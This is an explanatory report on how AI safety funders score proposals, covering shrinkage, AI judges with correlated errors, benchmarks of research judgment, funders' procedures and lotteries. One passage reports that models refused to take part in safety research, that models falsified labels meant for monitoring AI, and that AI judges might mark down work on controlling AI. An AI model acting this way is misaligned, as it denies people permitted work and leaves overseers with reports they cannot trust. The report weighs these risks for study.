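The most serious objection to shrinkage is that it could hide the best project. The formula shrinks every average's distance from the mean by the same proportion. This is correct if shared values and errors both follow bell curves, but a few research projects may be far better than the rest.

To test this, suppose one proposal in thirty is outstanding, with a shared value of 9, and the others average 5 with a variance of 0.5. The overall variance is still 1, so an organiser who looked only at variances would again get a k of 4. The table compares the standard formula with the best possible estimate for this mix, assuming three judges whose errors have a variance of 4, as before.

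| Average of three judges | Chance that the proposal is outstanding | Standard formula | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 3% | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 24% | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 76% | 6.8 | 8.3 |

The objection is right that a proposal with an average of 9 is probably outstanding and that the standard formula marks it down far too much. But when all proposals have three ratings, the same ones win under either estimate, because both estimates rise with the average.

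The standard formula can rank proposals in the wrong order when they have different numbers of ratings. Suppose a rival proposal averages 7.67 from nine judges. The standard formula gives 6.9 for the rival and 6.8 for the proposal with three ratings, but the best estimates are 7.0 and 8.3. A funder using the standard formula would therefore turn down what is probably the outstanding project.

Sempere's experiment with nine grants suggested that a score may also understate how much the best work is worth. If each extra point on the scale meant ten times the value, the proposal with three ratings would be worth about 1.6 times as much as the other proposal, even under the standard bell-curve model. This is because its true score is more uncertain, and so more likely to be far above the estimate.

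Efron and Morris anticipated the problem and proposed limiting how far any one average can move. With a limit of one standard error, which is 1.15 points for three judges, the average of 9 would shrink only to about 7.8. The right limit depends on how common outstanding projects are, and a round of thirty proposals with one or two high averages provides almost no evidence about that. The judges' errors can also be extreme. If a high average rests on one very enthusiastic judge, perhaps a friend of the applicant, it should be shrunk more rather than less.

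When a proposal has a very high average from few judges, the safest response is to get more ratings before deciding. In this example, two more ratings of the proposal with a 9 would, about five times in six, correctly show whether it was outstanding.

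## Adding AI judges to a small panel

An AI model can read thirty proposals in minutes for a few dollars. An organiser with only three qualified judges could also ask ten models for scores, giving each proposal thirteen. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so their ten scores carry less information than ten independent scores would.

### What ten AI scores are worth

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that judges' errors are independent. If any two judges' errors correlate at c instead, n equally accurate judges are worth

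n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. This is their effective number. Ten judges with c at 0.5 count as 1.8, and no number of extra judges can take the total past 1 / c, which is 2.

Suppose the foundation adds ten AI scores to its three human ones. Each AI score is as accurate as a human's, with an error variance of 4. The AI errors correlate at 0.5 with one another and not at all with the humans' errors.

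| How the foundation combines the scores | Error variance | Panel reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Three human judges only | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| Plain average of all thirteen scores | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| Ten AI scores averaged first, then counted as a fourth judge | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Thirteen judges with independent errors, for comparison | 0.31 | 0.76 |

A plain average of all thirteen scores is slightly worse than the three humans' scores alone, because ten of the scores come from AI models that share mistakes. Counting the AI scores together as one judge avoids this.

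Running one model several times helps least. Averaging reduces the randomness in its answers, but its errors about a field will probably recur on every run. Changing the prompt helps little more. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and at 0.34 between judges from different families.

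Using different models helps more, though less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. The nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, and the best single model did about as well as their majority vote or better. On one dataset, all nine agreed on about a third of the items and were wrong on 9 per cent of those.

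Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same items. The comparison is biased in the humans' favor, because the answer most people gave was counted as right even when it was wrong.

Better models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested AI judges on choosing the better of two AI answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

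An organiser should still prefer the three strong models. Their majority vote was right 93 per cent of the time on the same questions, compared with 60 per cent for the ten weaker judges, with ties counted as wrong. The effective number measures only how much judges duplicate each other, so ten independent but inaccurate judges can be worse than one accurate judge.

The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to use AI judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the strongest models, with a correlation of 0.40 between judges from the same company and 0.42 between judges from different companies.

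The formula uses the correlation between judges' errors, not their scores. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that the scores of 13 AI judges correlated at 0.49 to 0.71, and concludes that no panel of such judges could be worth more than 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges. But scores also correlate when judges agree on the right answer, so these figures probably overstate how redundant the judges are. Measuring errors requires correct answers, and for safety proposals the nearest substitute is the average score from several human judges.

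### An AI reviewer beside human ones

A single AI judge adds most when its mistakes differ from the humans'. The most detailed evidence comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews on whether each was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

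On average, 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48 per cent for each paper's best human reviewer and 36 per cent for its worst. The other two models scored about the same as the best human. Between 82 and 86 per cent of each model's criticisms were factually correct, compared with 92 per cent of the best human reviewer's, but more of the models' correct points were important.

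The models could make at most five criticisms each, while human reviewers made about nine on average. The limit may have helped the models, since a reviewer who lists only the five strongest points will have a better average than one who also includes minor points. The scientists also disagreed about which criticisms mattered. When two of them rated the importance of the same criticism on a three-level scale, they agreed 60 per cent of the time (kappa = 0.31).

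The overlap between reviewers matters more for a panel. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another and checked whether the two made the same point. They matched in 21 per cent of pairs when both reviewers were AIs, 3 per cent when both were human and 5 per cent when one was human and the other an AI. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, and one shared point is a larger fraction of the possible pairs between two short lists. After allowing for length, the AI reviewers still repeated each other roughly three times as often as the humans did.

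An AI reviewer added nearly as much variety as another human would have, but a second and third AI added much less. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were points that no human had made, and the scientists considered 82 per cent of those correct. The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they didn't know what a field treats as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that CERN usually keeps internal. Safety research has fewer settled customs, but a model could similarly misjudge which assumptions the field already accepts.

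A larger trial had similar results. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added one unscored AI review to each of 22,977 submissions. In survey results quoted by the Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research, 47 per cent of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that humans would struggle to find. About as many said it had missed things humans would catch, and only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation.

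### Models that approve too much

A funder might want AI to remove the weak proposals before the experts read any. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,099 research plans extracted from ICLR submissions, with the results removed. It classed each plan as sound or unsound using the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the paper. On average, twelve models approved 92 per cent of the sound plans and 74 per cent of the unsound ones.

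The reviewers had seen the results, so some plans may have looked fine until the experiments failed. But when machine learning researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing the results, the models still approved 65 per cent of those the researchers considered unsound.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. Their approval rate fell to 20 per cent for unsound plans and 36 per cent for sound ones. The gap between the two rates was 16 percentage points, compared with 18 with the ordinary prompt, so the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models with the ordinary prompt, rejected every plan with the strict one.

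An organiser who uses AI scores should therefore use a model's ranking of proposals and ignore whether it rates them as good. Adjusting for harshness corrects the approval rate, but an 18-point gap is too small to justify letting a model reject proposals by itself. If half the plans in a pool were sound, only 55 per cent of those approved with the ordinary prompt would be sound.

### Tests of research judgment

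Some tests of research judgment put AI ahead of experts and others put it far behind. The tests ask for different kinds of judgment.

AI outperformed human experts in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). Models and 24 experts worked on eight set problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Both the models and the experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran all the experiments. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

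Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, against about $9,100 for an expert. The comparison favoured the experts, because each problem had at least two of them and only the best attempt counted.

The problems also suited a fast experimenter, because researchers could check their progress with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They note that the test does not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

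In the rTaste study, agents built on six models ranked 415 experiments of their own, in sets of five, without seeing any results. Kanke found that in 38 per cent of sets, the agent's first choice was the experiment that AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent had written down first matched the auditors' top choice about as often. All the ratings came from AI models, so some of the apparent skill may be taste that agents and auditors share.

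*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what models would choose to work on. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, using only papers published up to 2025, and the study compared these with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals resembled the 2026 papers much less closely than those papers resembled one another, at about 26 per cent of that level in the papers they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas.

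A low score could mean that the models had original ideas, since the test rewards resemblance to what people did. It could also reflect the fact that researchers in 2026 could read new work as it appeared, while the models could not. To check the first possibility, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that most were weak rather than overlooked opportunities.

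*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest test to the work of a safety panel. Ten safety researchers scored proposals by Claude Opus 4.6, and 19 models predicted which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. On 92 pairs where the researcher was confident and saw a clear difference, other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, predicted it 60 per cent of the time. The top score among 19 models guessing independently would also have been about 60 per cent. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, so it may have had some skill.

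| Test | What the AI decides | Sees results before deciding? | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Which experiment to run next on a set problem | Yes, after every experiment | Measured performance |
| rTaste | Which of its own five experiments is best | No | AI auditors' ratings |
| IdeaTaste | What to work on | No | Papers that people later published |
| TASTE | Which of two safety proposals is better | No | A safety researcher's preference |

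In TasteVal, a poor choice wastes a few hours, and the model can correct it after seeing the next result. The other tests don't provide this feedback, and neither does reading a grant proposal. A model can be excellent at running experiments and still be unable to judge which problems matter. Similarly, the model that Wen and colleagues trained could predict which of two methods would score higher, but its predictions didn't show whether either was worth developing. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can help carry out funded work, but the other tests are more relevant to choosing which work to fund, and they give little reason to let a model replace a human judge.

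The safety researchers in the TASTE study also agreed little with one another. Before any discussion, two researchers comparing proposals on the same question preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a single-rater reliability of about 0.1. One model had written all the proposals, usually three to a question, so they may have been too similar to rank easily.

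Baig and colleagues report that holding a discussion and keeping only confident judgments together raised agreement to 68 per cent. But across all judgments, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49 per cent afterwards, no better than before. Among confident judgments it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but with about 70 comparisons in each group, that rise could easily be chance. The lack of a clear improvement after discussion fits the results from grant panels.

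### Correcting many AI scores with a few human ones

AI scores can still be useful when there are too many items for people to read. The method is called prediction-powered inference. The organiser has people rate a random sample, measures the AI's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the AI's average on the rest:

corrected average = AI average on unread items − (AI average − human average) on the sample

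Suppose a funder has 340 proposals and wants to know their average quality, perhaps to see whether a training programme has improved the field. A panel of three reads 40 chosen at random, and an AI scores all 340.

1. On the 40 proposals, the AI averages 6.9 and the panel 5.7, so the AI scores 1.2 points too high.
2. On the other 300, the AI averages 6.8. Subtracting 1.2 gives 5.6.
3. If the gap between AI and panel has a standard deviation of 1.3 across proposals, the uncertainty in the 1.2 is 1.3 / √40, or 0.21.
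4. If the AI's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the uncertainty in the 6.8 is 1 / √300, or 0.06. Squaring the two, adding them and taking the root gives 0.21, or a 95 per cent margin of 0.42 points.

With the foundation's usual variances, the 40 panel averages alone would have a margin of 0.47. The panel would have to read about 51 proposals instead of 40 to reach 0.42 without the AI.

The saving is small because the human ratings are noisy. Even an AI that scored every proposal's shared value exactly couldn't remove the errors in the human ratings used to check it. With plenty of AI-scored items, the largest possible saving in human ratings equals their reliability, which is 43 per cent for the panel of three and 20 per cent for a single judge. Another limit applies when the items are AI answers. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction can reduce the human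 labels needed by more than half if the AI judge is no more capable than the model it is judging.

The method also doesn't help the organiser choose winners, because subtracting 1.2 from every AI score leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction could change the ranking if the organiser measured the error separately for different kinds of proposal, such as theory and experiments, but then each estimate would depend on fewer human ratings.

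Yes-or-no judgments need a slightly different correction. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide whether 65,704 pairs of criticisms made the same point. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 87.1 per cent of the true matches and wrongly matched 3.2 per cent of the rest. So

true rate = (rate the AI reports − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032)

If the AI reports matches in 6 per cent of pairs, the true rate is about 3.3 per cent, because roughly half of its matches are false. If the AI wrongly matched 5 per cent of pairs instead of 3.2, the corrected rate would be 1.2 per cent. Because the result is this sensitive to the error rates, the final margin of error has to include the uncertainty in a small human sample. Kim and colleagues included it, and their interval for the overlap between humans and AI runs from 0.3 to 9 per cent.

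The sample also has to be random. If people read only the proposals that the AI rated highly, its average error on those may be quite different from its average error on the rest. The organiser also needs a new sample whenever the model changes or applicants learn which model is judging them.

### Risks in judging safety work

Applicants can use the judging model too. Suppose its score for a proposal varies with the wording, with a standard deviation of about half a point. An applicant who tries twenty versions and submits the highest-scoring one can expect to gain about 0.9 points without improving the research. Keeping the model secret only partly prevents this, because a version that exploits one model's mistakes will often exploit another's.

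Models may also prefer proposals that models like them wrote. Kanke found that agents' rankings of their own experiments agreed more with judges from the same company than with those from other companies, although the judges did not know who had proposed what. This suggests shared taste more than favouritism, but either could help an applicant who drafts with the judge's own model. Using judges from several companies would reduce that advantage. In the TASTE study, swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so an organiser should ask in both orders and average the answers.

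Human judges who see an AI's score first may drift towards it. Suppose each of the foundation's three judges moves halfway towards the same AI score, which is as accurate as one human's. The correlation between two judges' scores rises from 0.2 to 0.67, which makes the panel look far more reliable, with an apparent reliability of 0.86. But the error variance of the panel's average is still 1.33, the same as without the AI. The error variance would have fallen to 1 if the judges had scored alone and the foundation had then averaged all four scores.

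The Alignment journal plans to avoid this by showing reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own. It accepts that reviewers may then miss the chance to follow up the AI's points in their first report. But it also intends to let reviewers use AI freely, so some may consult a model before forming an opinion. A small panel could ask its judges to write down a score before using any AI tool. The journal may also use AI to improve the human judgments without giving it a vote, by offering reviewers private AI comments on their draft reports. ICLR did this in 2025, and 27 per cent of the reviewers who received such comments revised their reviews.

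AI judges may also give biased scores to safety proposals that aim to monitor, restrict or shut down models like them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part. In July 2026 Anthropic described cases in which models from several developers misbehaved, for example by falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. Neither study tested models as judges of proposals, so the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

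Refusals are easy to notice, and the organiser can treat them as missing scores. A slight tendency to mark down work on controlling AI is much harder to spot. The funder with 40 human-rated proposals could compare the AI judge's average error on proposals about controlling AI with its average error on the rest. With twenty of each, the margin of error on that comparison would be about 0.8 points either way, so a bias of half a point, enough to decide many close cases, would probably go unnoticed.

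## How funders of safety research turn ratings into grants

AI models can't yet replace the experts who judge safety proposals, and very few experts do this for a living. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide, or 70 to 90 counting programme leaders and advisers. Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it.

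According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. A billion dollars divided among 30 to 60 people is between $17 million and $33 million each.

Safety research may get more money as a result of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. The company's founders have promised to give away stock worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Safety will get only part of that, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The shares could also lose value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and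 suspects that the main safety funders have much of their wealth in AI.

The shortage of staff causes delays for applicants. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient turn down promising proposals or leave them waiting because it had nobody to examine them. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, puts the average wait for a charitable grant at more than six months, though it has an interest in making other funders look slow. Some funders are faster. Applicants to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* call for proposals, which closed in October 2026, could expect a final decision within eight weeks.

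Not everyone agrees that the field lacks grantmakers. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that for each grantmaker Coefficient doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who has evaluated grants for another funder replied that five organisations, which he or she named, could each use an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want to rely less on Coefficient, that some extra spending falls below its standard, and that staff can't recheck every grantee's needs every few months. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient, had earlier said that it had too few staff, but was surprised by how few excellent, ready-made projects the team found when it looked for ones it had missed. The shortage therefore depends partly on how high a funder sets its standard and how long it spends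 on each grant.

### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund averages scores

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) uses the simplest procedure of the three described here. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* sets it out:

1. One fund manager, the principal investigator, studies the application, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5.
2. Other managers may read the application and the assessment and add their own scores.
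3. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3.
4. Other reviewers check matters such as charity law. Almost all approved applications pass.

Managers can give a negative score to a project they think would do harm, such as by speeding up AI progress. Scores of 5, 5 and −5 average 1.67, so one manager's strong objection can stop a project that two others strongly support.

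The second step is the weak one because colleagues see the investigator's assessment before they score. Suppose two colleagues each move their scores halfway towards the investigator's. With the error variance of 4 used throughout, the average of the three scores has an error variance of 2 instead of 1.33, so the three judges together are only as accurate as two independent ones. Colleagues could avoid this by scoring the application before they read the assessment and again afterwards, since the assessment may contain facts they need.

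### The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders take turns

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recruits temporary evaluators, called recommenders, and does not ask them to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes its method, the S-Process:

1. For each application, every recommender states how much good the first dollar would do and how that value falls as the project gets more money.
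2. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns allocating small sums. At each turn, the money goes to whichever project that recommender now values most.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their figures, and the algorithm recalculates.
4. The funder decides how much to rely on each recommender and can adjust the final grants.

Suppose a recommender with $60,000 values the first dollar to project X at 10 units and the first dollar to project Y at 6, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero when a project has $100,000. The first $40,000 goes to X, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 6, the same as Y's. The algorithm then splits the remaining $20,000 so that the next dollar to each project stays equally valuable, which leaves X with $47,500 and Y with $12,500. If someone else had already given X $40,000, the algorithm would have split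 the recommender's money between the two projects from the start, and Y would have received $37,500.

A project therefore needs only one recommender who values it highly to get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF says that its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Its 2025 round included an artificial recommender that used the average of all twelve recommenders' values. In the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), this average accounts for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended, and for nothing in 57 of the 88 listed recommendations. Other recommenders' money may already have covered those 57 projects' needs, so this doesn't prove that the average recommender disliked them. But some grants clearly depended on a few people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established safety group, got $1.56 million of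 its $1.61 million from a track with three recommenders, and $46,000 from the main track, which had six.

Lightcone Commons, whose developers helped build the S-Process, now offers a similar system to other donors. It pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money that funders entrust to them. The fee attracts people to a job with too few workers, but it rewards them for winning funders' confidence rather than directly for accurate judgments.

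### The Alignment Project judges in two stages

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants entered the project's first round. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the project's total funding reached £27 million.

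The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the stages of the application process. Applicants first described their problem and approach in up to 500 words, with short sections on results and budget. Reviewers judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team. Each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. A panel that excluded the sponsors made the final assessment. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria.

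Keeping sponsors off the panel is a good rule, since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will find it hard to judge it neutrally. The UK AI Security Institute set a tight timetable, with one week between the application deadline and the shortlist, and probably did not expect 800 entries when it did so. It planned final decisions for November 2025 and announced the grants in February 2026. It also promised another round for the summer, but *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

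### What better selection is worth

A short formula, which animal and plant breeders have long used, shows what a funder gains by choosing on scores instead of at random:

gain = selection intensity × spread of shared values × √R

Selection intensity is how far the chosen group's average score lies above the overall average, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the intensity is 1.75 for the top tenth and 1.50 for the top sixth. The spread is the standard deviation of the shared values, and √R is the correlation between the panel's scores and those values.

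If a funder supports the top-rated tenth of proposals and single-rater reliability is 0.2, the proposals chosen by one judge will average 0.78 standard deviations above the mean of all proposals in true value. That average rises to 1.15 with three judges and 1.52 with twelve, so the second and third judges together add as much as the next nine. Perfect judgment would give an average of 1.75.

The formula also helps a funder decide whether to find more judges or more proposals. Suppose its judges have time for 300 readings and it can make ten grants:

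| Proposals | Readings of each | Share funded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 in 30 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 in 15 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 in 10 | 1.15 |
| 60 | 5 | 1 in 6 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 12 | 2 in 5 | 0.84 |

Two to five readings per proposal work about equally well. The worst choice is to read a few proposals very carefully, because even excellent reviewers can't choose a project that nobody submitted. But the table's figures depend on extra proposals being as good as the rest, and they leave out the applicants' time. A funder that triples its applications by attracting weak ones will gain less than the table shows.

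### Reading in stages

All the options in the table give every proposal the same number of readings, but a staged process does better. Suppose one judge reads each of 100 proposals, and five more judges read the 40 that scored highest, which also takes 300 readings in total. If the funder then ranks those 40 on all six scores and picks ten, the gain is 1.30 instead of 1.15. Having five judges read all 100 proposals would produce about the same gain but take 500 readings.

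The first cut should be generous, because a project rejected at that stage gets no later reading. The Alignment Project kept about one application in eight at the first stage and then funded 59 per cent of the shortlist, so most of its selection happened on the short applications. If one person with a reliability of 0.2 had scored each of them, a project two standard deviations above the mean, better than about 98 per cent of the field, would have had only a 39 per cent chance of making the shortlist. With three such readers, the chance would have been 59 per cent. An AI model could supply a cheap extra reading at this stage, but it shouldn't make the decision, because such models approve too many unsound plans.

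### Three rules, three sets of grants

After the readings, a funder still has to combine the scores. Suppose three judges score six projects on the ARM Fund's scale, and there is money for two:

| Project | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 4 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 3 |
| R | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 3 |
| S | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.00 | 5 |
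| T | 5 | 2 | −5 | 0.67 | 5 |
| U | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 |

- A funder that averages the scores picks P and Q.
- A funder that lets one champion decide, and so goes by the highest single score, picks S and T.
- A funder that uses a partial lottery might draw lots among projects within a point of the funding line, which is 2.5, halfway between the second and third averages. P is clear of that range and wins outright. Q, R and S draw lots for the other grant.

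Averaging is the best rule when the judges are equally well informed and no project is vastly better than the rest. In the simple model, choosing the top tenth of projects by the average of their three scores gains 1.15 standard deviations. Choosing by the highest of the three gains only 0.92, because the highest score is often high by luck.

### When one enthusiast should be enough

A champion rule makes sense if a few projects are worth far more than the others and only some judges can recognise them. Suppose an outstanding project looks like a 9 out of 10 to the one judge on a panel of three who knows its subfield, and like a 5 to the other two, while ordinary projects average 5. With the usual rating errors, a funder that takes the top tenth of projects will fund the outstanding one 36 per cent of the time if it ranks them by average score and 56 per cent of the time if it ranks them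 by highest score.

The ARM Fund averages its managers' scores, even though it also wants to back projects that will probably fail but would do immense good if they succeeded. The two can be compatible, since a manager can give such a project a 5. But averaging is a problem when managers disagree about the odds of success, because the scale is capped too low to show differences in value as large as those in Sempere's experiment.

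Judges could avoid the problem by estimating value directly, much as SFF's recommenders do. Suppose scores of 1 to 5 stand for values of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, and negative scores for equal amounts of harm. If each judge is equally likely to be right, S is worth 34 units, P 23 and Q 8. T is worth only 1, because the possible harm nearly cancels the possible benefit. A funder that averaged the judges' values would fund S and P. But it would also give enormous weight to any judge who often gives 5s, so it needs some evidence that the judges who give high scores are right more often than chance.

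The strongest reason not to let a champion decide alone is that the project might be harmful. If each judge has a one in ten chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one judge makes that mistake is 27 per cent with three judges and 72 per cent with twelve. Discussion among the judges should lower that chance. SFF also lets recommenders publicly disown a grant, but the grant can still go ahead.

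Giving every judge a veto would cause the opposite problem. Twelve judges who each wrongly see danger in a tenth of harmless projects would together block 72 per cent of them. It seems better to have people who know the particular danger judge harm separately, and then let champions choose among the projects that pass. Limiting each champion's budget also helps, because one person's bad judgment can then waste only that person's share.

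### What a lottery costs

Even when the evidence is weak, the project with the higher average score is the better choice. People sometimes defend partial lotteries by saying that a funder loses nothing by choosing at random between two projects that scores can't separate, but this is true only if the projects are equally promising.

If the foundation with thirty proposals, three judges and five grants funds the proposals with the five highest average ratings, they will be worth about 0.95 points more than a typical proposal. Under the Swiss National Science Foundation's rule, this foundation would award most of the grants by lottery among about a dozen proposals, which would reduce the gain by about a quarter, to about 0.7 points. If this foundation drew lots only for the last grant, among the proposals ranked fifth to eighth, the gain would be about 0.02 points smaller than with no lottery.

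A narrow lottery therefore has little downside. It saves judges from arguing over differences they can't see and keeps personal connections from settling close cases. Because only chance separates winners from losers, comparing them later shows what a grant achieves, though a small funder would have to combine results from many rounds.

The Swiss foundation's own lotteries include few proposals because it collects far more votes on each one. The published evaluation examined which funding decisions changed but did not test whether the resulting research was better. A safety funder should also resolve any concerns about harm before the draw, so that a dangerous project can't win by luck.

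### The dispute over rubrics

Critics, some of whom lead organisations that the major safety funders have rejected, complain that these funders judge applications informally. The funders may publish the questions they consider, but they don't tell rejected applicants their scores or how much each question counted. The critics point to American grants for homelessness services, which use a rubric that lists the criteria and the points available for each. Independent judges award the points for specific results, and the organisers publish the totals.

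Some proponents of written weights argue that writing them down forces a funder to decide what matters. Without this step, they say, grantmakers tend to favour work like their own, such as research over political advocacy. They would let a grantmaker overrule the points total, but the grantmaker would have to explain why.

One objection is that applicants would chase points. An advocacy group that earned credit for meeting officials could arrange hundreds of pointless meetings. The critics reply that a good rubric would also score the meetings' quality.

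Grantmakers emphasize that scoring applications is only part of their job. Hazell spent about a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than making grants, such as advising grantees, and also encouraged applicants to change their plans or budgets. Muehlhauser expects newly hired staff to spend most of their time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for this work. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers judge proposals using a mixture of personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

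Grantmakers' favourite example of successful informal judgment is MATS, a fellowship programme that got its first $250,000 in 2019 as a side project with no permanent full-time staff. It would have lost points on a rubric that rewarded a track record. But grantmakers chose this example because it succeeded. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article cited the foundation's early grant to OpenAI as a decision that looks bad in hindsight. One success and one failure are weak evidence about how well informal judgment works.

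Finding and shaping projects could well matter more than scoring them. Moving from three judges to twelve gains 0.37 standard deviations, so a grantmaker whose advice improved every funded project by that much would be as valuable as nine extra judges. Nobody seems to have measured how much such advice helps. Rubrics can still help, because somebody has to decide whether the reshaped project deserves the money, and the person who reshaped it is badly placed to do so. The Alignment Project had sponsors who improved proposals, as well as published criteria and a separate panel.

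The evidence that rubrics make judges more reliable is weak. Trials of reviewer training found no clear benefit, and the psychiatrists who rated AI replies disagreed even about what a written criterion meant. A rubric may also raise agreement just by rewarding things that are easy to count.

The stronger argument for rubrics is openness, since a rejected applicant can learn from a score on a known criterion and challenge it if it seems wrong. A large funder could also test how rubrics affect reliability by giving one to a randomly chosen half of its judges. Detecting a rise in single-rater reliability from 0.2 to 0.3 would take several hundred applications, each scored by three judges from each half, so a round the size of the Alignment Project's would be enough.

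## Choosing winners in hackathons and prizes

Hackathon and prize judges have one advantage over grant reviewers because they can look at finished work. But a hackathon team usually has only a weekend to produce it, and the judges are mostly volunteers with minutes to spend on each entry. Contests also have to pick a winner and have only a few top places, whereas a funder can back ten projects of similar promise. This matters because panels are least reliable when choosing among good entries.

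The organiser then announces the result publicly, which makes mistakes awkward to fix. After a hackathon in London, the blockchain project Midnight corrected its scoring process and invited all the teams to finish their projects for a new contest in March 2026.

### How Apart Research judges its hackathons

Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, had run 55 hackathons and research sprints with more than 6,000 participants by early 2026. Teams submit a short report, with code and data where relevant. Apart has often asked judges whether the project advances the topic, whether it makes advanced AI safer, and whether the method is sound and reproducible.

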